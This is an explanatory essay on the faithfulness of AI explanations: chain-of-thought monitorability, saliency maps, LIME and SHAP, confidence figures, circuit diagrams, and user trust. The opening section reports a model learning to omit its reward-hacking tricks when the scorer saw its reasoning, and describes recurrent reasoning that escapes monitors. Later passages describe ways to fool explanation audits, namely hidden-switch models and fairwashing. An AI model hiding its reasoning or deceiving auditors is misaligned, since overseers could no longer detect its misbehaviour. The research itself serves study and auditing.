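A model's written reasoning can become less candid if the scorer sees it during training. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a safety document for Google's Gemini 4 Argon that describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which the scorer could see the reasoning. The model left out 11.2% of the tricks it used to earn undeserved reward at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. Mentions of such tricks stayed roughly constant in a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from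 the scorer, so training had apparently taught the model to leave them out because mentioning them lowered its reward.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a way round this problem. They add a stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without anyone judging whether the reasoning is good or bad. The quantity they increase is called mutual information,

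I(C; A) = H(A) − H(A | C)

where C is the reasoning, A the output and H a measure of uncertainty. If a reader could narrow the output down to one of eight equally likely options before seeing the reasoning, and to one of two afterwards, the reasoning has supplied 3 − 1 = 2 bits. In their tests, the training made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe responses and made the reasoning more consistent with the output. But a story that the model makes up to fit a decision it has already reached can also be highly informative about that decision, so a high score doesn't establish that the text contains the real cause.

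### Reasoning that the model never writes down

The argument that hard problems force a model to write depends on how much the network can do between one token and the next. Each layer uses results from the layers below it, so a network with 80 layers can do a chain of at most about 80 dependent steps before it produces a token. To go further, the model has to write a token, take it in as new input and start again at the first layer. A thousand tokens allow a chain of up to 80,000 steps, but the chain has to pass through a written token each time it returns to the first layer.

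A technique called recurrent depth, or opaque recurrence, weakens this constraint. The network runs some of its layers several times before it writes the next token:

h ← f(h), repeated T times

Here h is the internal state and f is the block of repeated layers. If 40 of the 80 layers run four times, the model can run 40 + 4 × 40 = 200 sequential steps between tokens. The intermediate results stay as activations, which no reader sees.

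OpenAI's Astra, released in September 2026, reportedly uses this technique to a limited extent. Buck Shlegeris, head of the safety organisation Redwood Research, says he doesn't know whether Astra is much harder to monitor than earlier models, but he worries that OpenAI could increase the recurrence until the written reasoning is no longer useful for monitoring (Slashdot, *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts*, 2026, quoting TechCrunch). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that preserving the ability to monitor reasoning is a core goal of the company's research. He was an author of Korbak, Balesni and colleagues' *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which warned that this ability may be fragile and urged developers to consider how their design decisions affect it.

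OpenAI's tests found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, according to the company's system card, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. That finding alone doesn't show whether recurrent depth was the cause.

Models can also get better at unwritten reasoning without any new technique. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, with p_i the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it,

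perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln p_i)

Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. In the study, Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after their initial training could solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, and that some changes to the network's design had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could also increase a model's control over what its reasoning reveals. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring to become harder as models improve. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning. Lowering perplexity is a central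 aim of training, so developers can't easily avoid the problem by giving up one unpopular technique.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that pre-release tests of new models indicate that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are already weakening.

If a model writes down less of the reasoning behind its answer, users may not notice, because the text in the thinking panel can stay the same length. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested Ouro, a family of open models that repeat their layers, at different numbers of repetitions. On most tasks, the models wrote about the same amount at every setting, and changes in how much the text revealed had no significant relation to changes in its length. A summary of the text would also lack any reasoning the model didn't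 write down.

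## Do heat maps, confidence figures and feature pictures show what a model uses?

Software can calculate a heat map or a confidence figure from a network's own numbers, without relying on the model's description of itself, so these displays look more like measurements. However, there are many ways to do the calculation, and some give results that hardly depend on what the network has learned.

### How a saliency map works

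A saliency map is a heat map over an input that is meant to mark the parts that most influenced the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the input, such as the pixels of a photo, and S is the model's score for one answer, such as "bird". Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, illustrate this with a model that has only two inputs:

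S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose a model calculates a score by multiplying two inputs, 1 and 4, by the weights 3 and −1 and adding the results. The gradient is the pair of weights, (3, −1), so a map based on its size would colour the first input more strongly. Another common method multiplies the gradient by the input, which gives (3, −4), so its map would colour the second input more strongly. Both maps are correct. The gradient shows how sensitive the score is to each input, and the product shows how much each input added to or subtracted from the score. A user who sees only one map, with a label such as "what the AI looked at", can't tell which of these it shows.

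Many medical studies use Grad-CAM, which works on a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. Each neuron type in that layer produces a small grid of activations, F_k. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over each grid to get a weight α_k, then adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive values:

map = ReLU(Σ α_k F_k)

### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back, and redrew the maps for the same photo of a bird at each stage. A network with random weights can't recognise birds, so a map of what it recognises should change.

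The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same however many layers the researchers scrambled, so those two methods failed the test. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero on their way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. A crisp outline of a bird in one of these maps is therefore not good evidence that the network found the bird, because an edge detector would draw one too.

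Maps made by multiplying the gradient by the input still showed the bird after several stages of scrambling, although their pattern of positive and negative values had become unrelated to the original. The bird remained visible because part of the map is a copy of the photo. In the two-input model, for example, if x₂ is a black pixel with the value 0, the product for that pixel is 0 whatever its weight.

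The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks could only memorise the examples and did no better than guessing on new ones, yet the guided backpropagation map for a handwritten 0 still highlighted most of the digit.

#### Does the test itself hold up?

Guided backpropagation's failure may be less clear-cut than it seems. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the task. On images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation picked out that object and passed.

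The verdict also depends on how researchers measure similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map scored 0.963 out of 1 on a standard similarity measure after complete scrambling, which looks like a failure. But the tenth of the image it marked as most important overlapped with the original map's by only 10.9%, about what chance would give. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a similar conflict for a new method, SplitLRP. When the last three layers were scrambled, two measures put the similarity at about 0.99 and 1.00, while a third, SSIM, put it at 0.45–0.56. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves SSIM out of its tests, citing a 2023 finding that such scores can stay misleadingly high. A developer could probably get a method to pass by choosing a favorable measure.

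*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that passing is only a minimum requirement. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random pattern would pass easily, since new weights would give a new pattern, even though its maps would be worthless.

### Explanations built to mislead

Products often use LIME or SHAP to explain models that work from tables of facts, such as a loan applicant's income and age. Both methods make many altered copies of one person's record, run the model on them and fit a simple formula to the results. The weights in that formula become the explanation, for example "income mattered most".

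The altered records tend to look odd, and a dishonest company could exploit this. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a model e with two parts:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) if it doesn't

Here f is a biased model, ψ is a harmless one, and a third program selects which one to use. In one test, f rated defendants from Florida as high-risk if they were African American and low-risk if they weren't. LIME and SHAP mostly probed the model with altered records, which the third program mostly sent to ψ, and ψ used a meaningless feature that the researchers had added. LIME ranked that feature as the most important for 100% of the defendants in the test set. The trick worked less well on SHAP, but it still moved race out of first place for 84% of them. The decisions about real people matched f's in 100% of cases in the version built against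 LIME and 91% in the version built against SHAP.

The trick works only if the program can distinguish real records from altered ones fairly reliably. A model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an auditor who used several methods would have a better chance of noticing the trick.

"Fairwashing" needs no hidden switch. A company leaves its unfair model in place and explains it with a simpler model that behaves similarly but looks fairer. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, wrote a program that searches for such a stand-in among short lists of if-then rules. It minimises

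(1 − β) · disagreement + β · unfairness + λ · K

where K is the number of rules and β sets how much fairness counts. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups in the share of people who get a favourable prediction. In a test with US census data, the original model predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, and the gap between men and women was 13 percentage points. The program found a list of rules that agreed with 90.8% of the model's predictions and had a gap of 5.8 points.

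Explaining one decision at a time was even easier. For each of 2,634 women with an unfavourable prediction, the program found rules that gave the same prediction and had no gap among similar people. Each woman could therefore receive an explanation that fitted her case and appeared perfectly fair, even though the model was unfair.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that these stand-ins also fit later decisions and other companies' models, which makes them hard to detect. A company may not need a stand-in. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan if they belonged to that group, or that they would have got it with twice the income. Both statements might be true, and the bank can choose which to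 send. These papers show what a company could do, but they don't show that any company has done it.

### Heat maps on medical scans

Radiologists have good reason to want heat maps, which can direct them to something they missed. But some also take the maps to show what the model used. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a radiologist said that a heat map boosts confidence "because I can see what it saw".

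The best-known test of where the maps point is Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, which appeared in a journal in 2022. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and a separate group of radiologists did the same to show how closely people agree. The researchers then compared maps from seven methods with the first set of outlines. They used two measures:

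overlap = area in both the map and the outline / area in either

hit rate = share of cases in which the hottest pixel lies inside the outline

Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but the preprint reports that its average overlap was 26.6% lower than the second group of radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap was widest for findings that were small, complicated in shape or present in several places. The model was excellent at detecting tubes, pacemakers and other devices, but the map's hottest pixel was on the device in only 35.7% of cases. Saporta and colleagues note that when the map misses the device, it is hard to know whether the model used something else in the image or used the device and the map failed to show it.

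#### The right place is not enough

A map that highlights the right area can still give the wrong impression of how the model works. Suppose a model detects collapsed lungs and its map is red over the collapsed area. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, which would be in the same area, so the map would look equally convincing if the model had learned to recognise the drain instead. That model would do well on patients who are already being treated and miss those who still need treatment.

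A heat map can also look wrong to a doctor but correctly show what the model uses. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026) describe a flawed model that tells sick patients from healthy ones by patient information in the background of the image. A faithful map would highlight that background. The researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though the paper gives their own views. They recommend testing separately whether a map stays stable when the image changes slightly, whether it matches experts' markings, whether it matches the model's workings and whether it helps doctors, but they set no pass mark for any of these tests.

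Training can improve where a heat map points without making the map more faithful. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a model to name the type of brain tumour in an MRI scan. They trained another version with an added reward for maps that stay consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. To test faithfulness, they restored pixels to a blank image, hottest first, which should raise the model's probability quickly if the map is faithful. They also deleted pixels or whole regions in the same order, which should lower it quickly.

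| Measure | Ordinary training | Added reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest pixel is on the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the heat on the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Restoring pixels (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deleting pixels (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Deleting regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The new maps were clearly better placed, but the three tests gave conflicting results on whether they were more faithful. Both versions identified over 94% of pituitary tumours, but the hottest pixel was on the tumour in fewer than 13% of those cases. The maps may still show what the model used, because earlier work showed that a model can predict the tumour type in this dataset from other information, such as which slice of the brain the image shows.

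The results of such tests depend on how they are set up. A deleted patch has to be filled with something, and a grey square on a scan is unlike anything the model saw in training. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, lists patch size and the choice of filling among the decisions that affect the outcome.

#### Chatbots that read X-rays

Newer medical systems combine a language model with an image encoder so that doctors can ask questions about a scan. Their heat maps often show attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to the next step of the computation. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) compared these maps with the effect of hiding parts of the image. They divided each chest X-ray into 256 patches, covered the patches one at a time and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer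 changed.

If the patches with the most attention also had the most effect on the answer, the correlation would be close to 1. It was −0.098 for Google's MedGemma and −0.168 for a version fine-tuned on X-ray questions. The general-purpose model Qwen3-VL, tested with larger patches, scored −0.117. LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, scored +0.137, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the image had hardly any effect for the map to match. On a second set of X-rays, MedGemma's correlations were slightly positive, about 0.05 to 0.06. These results suggest that a doctor can learn almost nothing from these models' attention maps about which regions affected the answer.

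Sadanandan and Behzadan also argue that the maps miss the finding itself, and contrast them with Grad-CAM maps from ordinary X-ray classifiers. The contrast is weaker than they suggest, because one of the classifiers had only 20.9% of its heat inside the radiologists' outlines, while the best figure for a language model was 21.4%.

They tested another specialist model, CheXagent, by covering the area a radiologist had marked and comparing the effect with that of covering a random area of the same size. Covering the marked area had a much larger effect in one dataset but no larger effect in another. A model can therefore use the right region on one hospital's images and not on another's, and a heat map that always showed the expected region would hide this difference.

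#### What products show

Some products cleared by regulators display heat maps. In April 2026 the FDA cleared a new version of Lunit INSIGHT MMG, a program from the South Korean company Lunit that looks for breast cancer on mammograms (FDA, 2026). The program marks suspicious areas with a heat map and gives each breast an "Abnormality Score". Lunit's chest X-ray program also produces heat maps or contour lines, according to Sectra's *Lunit INSIGHT CXR*, but Lunit states that it is approved for sale in the EU and not cleared by the FDA.

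Some products may not show a heat map. An FDA order (2020) defined a class of software that alerts doctors to urgent scans but does not mark or highlight a location in the original image.

The published summary for the mammography program reports how well it told cancers from other cases in 2,412 mammograms and how well it located them, but no test of whether the map shows what produced the score. Such a test may matter less here than for a saliency map, because a product's heat map isn't always an explanation added afterwards. According to Innolitics' *Lunit INSIGHT MMG*, a third-party summary of an earlier version, the program scores each lesion and uses the highest score for the breast. If the marked areas are those lesions, the map shows an intermediate result that the program then uses, like the list of objects in a modular driving system, though it wouldn't show why the program marked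 an area as suspicious.

### Confidence figures

A figure such as "90% confident" can come from three places. It can be a probability that the model computes on the way to its answer. A classifier gives each possible answer i a score z_i and converts the scores to probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

If a model scores two possible answers 2 and 0, it computes probabilities of about 88% and 12% from those scores, so the percentages are part of the computation. A chatbot, though, computes probabilities for the next piece of text, not for whether a statement is true. If a correct answer could easily begin with either "Paris" or "The city of Paris", the probability is split between them, and neither may be high.

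A chatbot can also write "I'm 90% sure". It produces those words the same way as the rest of its text, so they may match its internal probabilities or just be what people usually write in such answers. Designers can create a confidence display too, for instance by rescaling a score or showing a green "high confidence" badge above some threshold. A user who sees only "90%" can't tell how the figure was produced.

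All three can be checked against the world. A figure is calibrated if, among all the answers marked with a probability p, a share p turn out to be right. If 100 answers are marked 90% and 70 are right, the display is overconfident by 20 percentage points. To summarise a whole test, researchers group the answers by confidence and average the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) · |share right in group b − average confidence in group b|

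If another 100 answers are marked 60% and 60 are right, the error is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10.

Calibration is different from faithfulness. If a company learns that its model is right 70% of the time when it computes 90%, it can change the label to 70%. The label then better reflects how often the model is right, but it no longer matches the number the model computed. A program that marked every answer 70% would also be perfectly calibrated if 70% were right, but the figure wouldn't help anyone find the wrong ones.

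OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" (2023) showed that training can worsen a model's calibration. After GPT-4's initial training, the probabilities it gave its answers on a multiple-choice exam closely matched how often those answers were correct. The match was less close after the later training that made it into an assistant.

People could easily misread Lunit's score as a percentage chance of cancer. The FDA summary says the score reflects the likelihood of cancer, and it gives a figure of 0.91 for how well the program separates mammograms with cancer from those without. This means that a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer would score higher than a randomly chosen one without it 91% of the time. Halving every score would leave that figure unchanged, so it can't establish that a score of 40 means a 40% chance.

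At its default threshold of 0.1, the program flagged 82% of the cancers and 18% of the other cases. If it did equally well on 1,000 women at a screening clinic, five of whom had cancer, it would flag about four women with cancer and 184 without. If the scores were probabilities, each of these 188 women would have at least a 10% chance of cancer, so about 19 or more should have it, but only four do. The clinic's figures are invented and the program may flag fewer healthy women in practice, but it is still safer to read the score as a ranking than as a percentage.

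### Pictures of what a neuron detects

Saliency maps concern one input at a time, while feature visualisation is meant to show what a neuron responds to in general. A program starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly changes it to make the neuron's activation as high as possible. For a neuron that detects feathers, the result might be a dreamlike pattern of feathers.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, made these pictures show whatever they chose. They added a small circuit to an image classifier, including a detector that distinguished photos from images made by the visualisation program with 99.5% accuracy. The altered neuron still responded to feathers in photos, but it responded to something else when the input was a visualisation, so its picture could show a doughnut or the *Mona Lisa*. Altering every neuron in the last layer reduced the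 classifier's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The model built to fool LIME likewise detects test inputs and responds to them differently.

Few companies would have a motive to do this, so Geirhos and colleagues also checked an ordinary network. If a picture shows what the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons as photos of cats. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations it produced were about as different from those for cat photos as the activations for unrelated photos were. They became more similar only in the last third.

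They also proved that the image that activates a neuron most reveals very little about how the neuron responds to other images. For example, two neurons could both reach their maximum of 1 for the same picture of feathers, while for nearly every other image the first gives 0.1 and the second gives 0.9. Their feature pictures would be identical, although the first neuron is highly selective and the second responds to almost anything. The researchers still consider the pictures useful for exploring a network, but not for confirming what it does or for an outside audit.

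### Circuit diagrams

Anthropic researchers used attribution graphs, published in 2025, to find that Claude added 36 and 59 by a different method from the one it described. Because a single neuron in a model can respond to several unrelated things, they trained a substitute network that breaks the activity into features that are easier to label. They then graphed which features affected which in producing a particular answer, and tested parts of the graph by changing features in the original model.

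In one example, Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas leading to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, Claude answered Sacramento. Neither a heat map nor a feature picture includes this kind of test.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and that the published examples are successes. Even these examples capture only a small part of what the model does. The substitute network chose the same next word as the original only about half the time, and the graphs don't explain why the model attends to particular earlier words. Understanding one graph took a few hours of work, even for prompts of a few dozen words. Anyone who sees only the finished diagrams could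 easily overestimate how much of the model researchers can explain.

Faster methods of ranking features are less reliable. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of turning those features up or down. The scores had a correlation of 0.25 to 0.28 with the size of a feature's effect, and near zero with whether it pushed the output up or down. A panel listing the "top features behind this answer" based on such scores would be only slightly informative.

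#### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, Anthropic let the public try this kind of intervention. Its researchers had found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when the model was given text about the Golden Gate Bridge or a picture of it. For 24 hours, anyone could talk to a version of the model with that feature fixed at a very high level. This version mentioned the bridge in nearly every answer, and when someone asked about its physical form, it said it was the bridge.

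This was good causal evidence, because Anthropic produced the behaviour by turning up the feature, without instructing or retraining the model to talk about the bridge. But Anthropic set the feature to about ten times its highest normal level, so the experiment is much weaker evidence of what the feature does in an ordinary conversation.

It was also excellent publicity. The same research had found features connected with deception, flattery and scam emails, and a chatbot obsessed with any of those would have been a less appealing advertisement. The company may have chosen a harmless feature for safety as well as for publicity, and the choice doesn't weaken the evidence. The discovery was of more limited use to users of the ordinary Claude, because the product did not show them which features were active when it answered their questions.

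## How do displays change people's trust, accurate or not?

Users usually can't check whether a thinking panel or a heat map is faithful, so its effect on them depends largely on how convincing it looks. Researchers have measured this effect in many experiments, but the results are hard to compare because "trust" can mean different things.

The easiest to measure is self-reported trust, for example how strongly people agree with "I trust this system" on a scale from 1 to 5. Reliance is what people do with the system's advice. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) measured both, recording how often people changed their own predictions to match a model's as well as how much they reported trusting it. Neither measure shows whether people can tell when the system is wrong. One way to put a number on that ability is

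discrimination = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

Someone who accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0. Calibrated trust, or relying on a system more where it is reliable and less where it isn't, requires a high score.

In a made-up example, a system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Its developer then adds a persuasive display.

| Measure | Answers only | With the display |
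|---|---|---|
| Self-reported trust (1–5) | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Right answers accepted | 60 of 80 (75%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 9 of 20 (45%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Discrimination | 30 points | 15 points |

Self-reported trust and reliance both go up, but discrimination, meaning how well users tell right answers from wrong ones, falls by half. Users still make fewer mistakes in total, 23 instead of 29, because they reject 8 right answers rather than 20, while accepting 15 wrong ones rather than 9. A display can therefore improve people's results with a mostly reliable system just by making them accept more of its answers, but it also makes them more likely to follow the system when it is wrong.

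### Watching a website work

People can value a service more when they see it working, even if the result is the same. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) had 266 people search for the same trip on a simulated flight-search website. Some got their results at once, while the others waited 10 to 60 seconds and saw either a plain progress bar or the same bar with a changing list of airline sites and fares. Everyone received the same flights at the same prices.

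People who saw the list rated the service at 5.36 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar. The rating combined questions about quality, willingness to use and pay for the service, and whether other people would approve. The gap was about 0.47 times the typical spread of the ratings, a standard measure of effect size called d. Ratings tended to fall as the wait grew longer, but they were higher with the list at every wait length.

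In a second experiment, 118 people tried two rival sites, one that answered instantly and one that made them wait. When the slow site showed its list, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, those shares were 42% and 23%.

The simulated site had nothing to search, so the effort it showed was only an animation. Buell and Norton argue that visible effort makes people feel the company has worked for them and that they owe it something in return. A site that really searched those airlines would presumably benefit just as much, so the effect doesn't depend on deception. The study measured perceived value and choice, not trust, and it predates chatbots based on large language models. A thinking panel that scrolls while the user waits gives a similar impression of effort and might have a similar effect, but that is an inference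 from travel websites.

### Reasons without content

In the copying-machine experiment that Weller worried about, an empty reason worked almost as well as a real one, at least when the person asking had only five pages to copy. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea on a mock-up of a diet app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, and ten got empty ones, for instance that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten got real ones, which described how the app used the details to calculate calories and nutrients and how certain a recommendation was.

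| Out of 10 people | No explanation | Empty | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The empty explanations raised reported trust nearly as much as the real ones, and slightly more people felt they understood the app. They also seem to have affected how much people relied on the app, because four people overrode the mother's stated dislike.

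However, the empty explanations did contain some information. One said that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". This gives no reason for the recommendation, but it does promise a result, and the group without explanations apparently got no such promise. Three people who rejected the salad mentioned that the app had promised a better result with it. The groups were also very small, and a gap of none versus four between two groups of ten would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Eiband and colleagues describe only a tendency. They suggest that future experiments compare real explanations with both empty ones and none, which would separate the effect of the content from the effect of getting any explanation.

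*The Illusion of Control* (2018) found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't do what they expected, they often blamed themselves, even when the controls had random effects.

Empty or weak explanations can also reduce trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. These results may differ from those for the diet app because its users had little else to judge it by, while most people have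 their own opinion of a song or can see what is in a photo. If so, empty explanations are more persuasive when users can't easily check them.

Going by the image-classifier result, a faithful display could also make people trust an accurate model less than they should, if the model relies on patterns they don't recognise.

### Feeling that you understand

Language models can now fluently explain almost any chart. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven specialist displays, such as a LIME chart for heart-attack risk and a heat map of a circuit board. Each person saw all seven both with and without written explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, and the order varied between people. With the explanations, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

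The reported effect sizes are 0.47 for understanding and 0.39 for trust. Each is the average change divided by the spread of individual changes, so they aren't directly comparable with a d calculated from two separate groups. If the changes roughly followed a bell curve, about two thirds of people felt they understood more with the text, and the rest felt they understood the same amount or less.

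Nobody tested whether participants actually understood more. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have produced an illusion of understanding, and they recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks for future work. They attribute nearly all of the rise in trust (0.24 of 0.26 points) to greater perceived understanding, but the same people gave both ratings on the same page, so anyone who rated generously would have raised both.

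The accuracy of the text is also uncertain. The only check described in the main part of the paper is a qualitative comparison with experts' explanations, made while the team was developing its instructions to the model. Those instructions also asked for any relevant improvements in accuracy from the original studies, so the text beside the circuit board ended with a statement that heat maps had helped inspectors find more defects. The circuit board was one of the two displays for which the text raised trust most, but people may have trusted the prediction more because of that endorsement, not because they could read the heat map.

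The time people spent on the pages is another reason for suspicion. The circuit-board text is nearly 200 words long, but across the seven displays people spent only about 5% longer on pages with text, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of them probably skimmed the text. If the mere presence of a tidy explanation raised the ratings, the effect would be much the same as in the diet app.

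People's feeling that they understand a model is an unreliable sign that they do. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) asked people how well they understood a loan model and then scored their answers to factual questions about its decisions. The correlation between ratings and scores was 0.33, so people's ratings accounted for only about 11% of the variation in their scores.

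#### A system that couldn't see colour

Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, tested whether explanations help people find a specific fault. They had AI systems answer questions about pictures, some of which they had first converted to greyscale. The 160 participants saw every picture in colour and didn't know about the change. Half saw only the systems' answers, and half also saw explanations. For the greyscale pictures, the researchers used only questions that the systems had answered correctly when given the colour version and wrongly when given the greyscale one.

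The explanations should have revealed the fault, but the systems guessed the missing colours. When asked what season a picture showed, one system wrongly answered autumn "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". Its input showed the shapes of the trees but not their colour.

Averaged over the four sets of results, explanations raised people's ratings of the faulty systems' ability to recognise colours from 1.74 to 2.20 out of 5, and of their overall competence from 1.71 to 2.05. The scores stayed low because people could see that the answers were wrong, so the explanations only partly misled them. Some of the higher ratings may have been deserved. The score for recognising shapes rose from 2.18 to 2.77, and a system can still recognise shapes in greyscale. The rise for colour is the clearest sign that the explanations misled people.

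Ratings don't show whether people would have followed the wrong answers. Sieker and colleagues describe two studies from 2021 that address this more directly. Bansal and colleagues had people classify texts and answer questions with help from an AI, and found that highlighting the important words made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Kim and colleagues found that visual explanations did not enable people to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. These findings make the developer's display in the made-up example above plausible.

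### When understanding lowers trust

If a system has a serious flaw, a good display should make people trust it less. Kaufman and colleagues tested this with a model that recommended loans to 24% of men and 1.4% of women. They showed 818 people, mostly with little or no knowledge of machine learning, explanations of seven decisions about applicants. Participants answered questions about what the model had decided, which factor mattered most and which factors pushed the decision one way or the other. They also rated how much they trusted the model and answered questions about whether it was fair.

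Across six existing kinds of chart, people who scored higher on the factual questions trusted the model less (a correlation of −0.28). Perceived bias explained almost all of this link. People who understood the charts noticed that the applicant's sex mattered, and those who noticed this trusted the model less. Once the researchers accounted for perceived bias, understanding had no significant effect on trust.

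A correlation can't show that the display caused the change, so they also ran three controlled comparisons. The table gives the effect sizes (d).

| Change | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add exact values to a chart of the biased model | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replace the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Use a busier chart for the same biased model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

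When a clear chart showed a fairer model, trust went up, as it should, so understanding doesn't lower trust in general. But the last row shows that a designer can also raise trust without improving the model. The busier version showed extra graphs when users moved the mouse over a factor, and the simpler version left out the axes. People understood the two almost equally well but noticed less bias with the busier one. That gain in trust was a little under half the gain from making the model fairer.

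People might notice discrimination less in a real product. The participants had to answer questions about it after every decision, which must have prompted some of them to look for it, and the applicant's sex was one of only five factors. Their own interests also affected their trust more than any chart did. Trust was much higher (d = 1.26) when people thought the model would give them a loan or would be right to refuse them one.

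The study measured how well people could read a chart, but it didn't test whether they could predict the model's mistakes. Someone could learn from the chart that the model takes a person's sex into account and still not know which of its next ten decisions will be wrong.

### Passengers and what the car admits

Passengers in a driverless car can't do much about its errors, so they may be better off not hearing about them. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) put 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator. Each person took three automated rides of about four minutes, during which the car announced what was ahead and why it was stopping, moving or changing lanes.

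On one ride the car's announcements were vague, using "vehicle" for anything from a bicycle to a lorry, which hid any mistakes in recognition. On the other two rides the announcements were specific, and mistakes such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist appeared in 1 of 22 announcements on one ride and 12 of 24 on the other. The car drove safely on all three rides.

| Average rating (1–7) | Vague | Specific, few mistakes | Specific, many mistakes |
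|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Felt anxious | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wanted to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

People were clearly more anxious when they heard many mistakes. According to the paper's abstract, vague explanations also made people feel less safe, but the results don't support this, because perceived safety didn't differ significantly between the vague ride and either of the specific ones. Vague explanations would also have kept people from telling whether the car's recognition system was good or bad.

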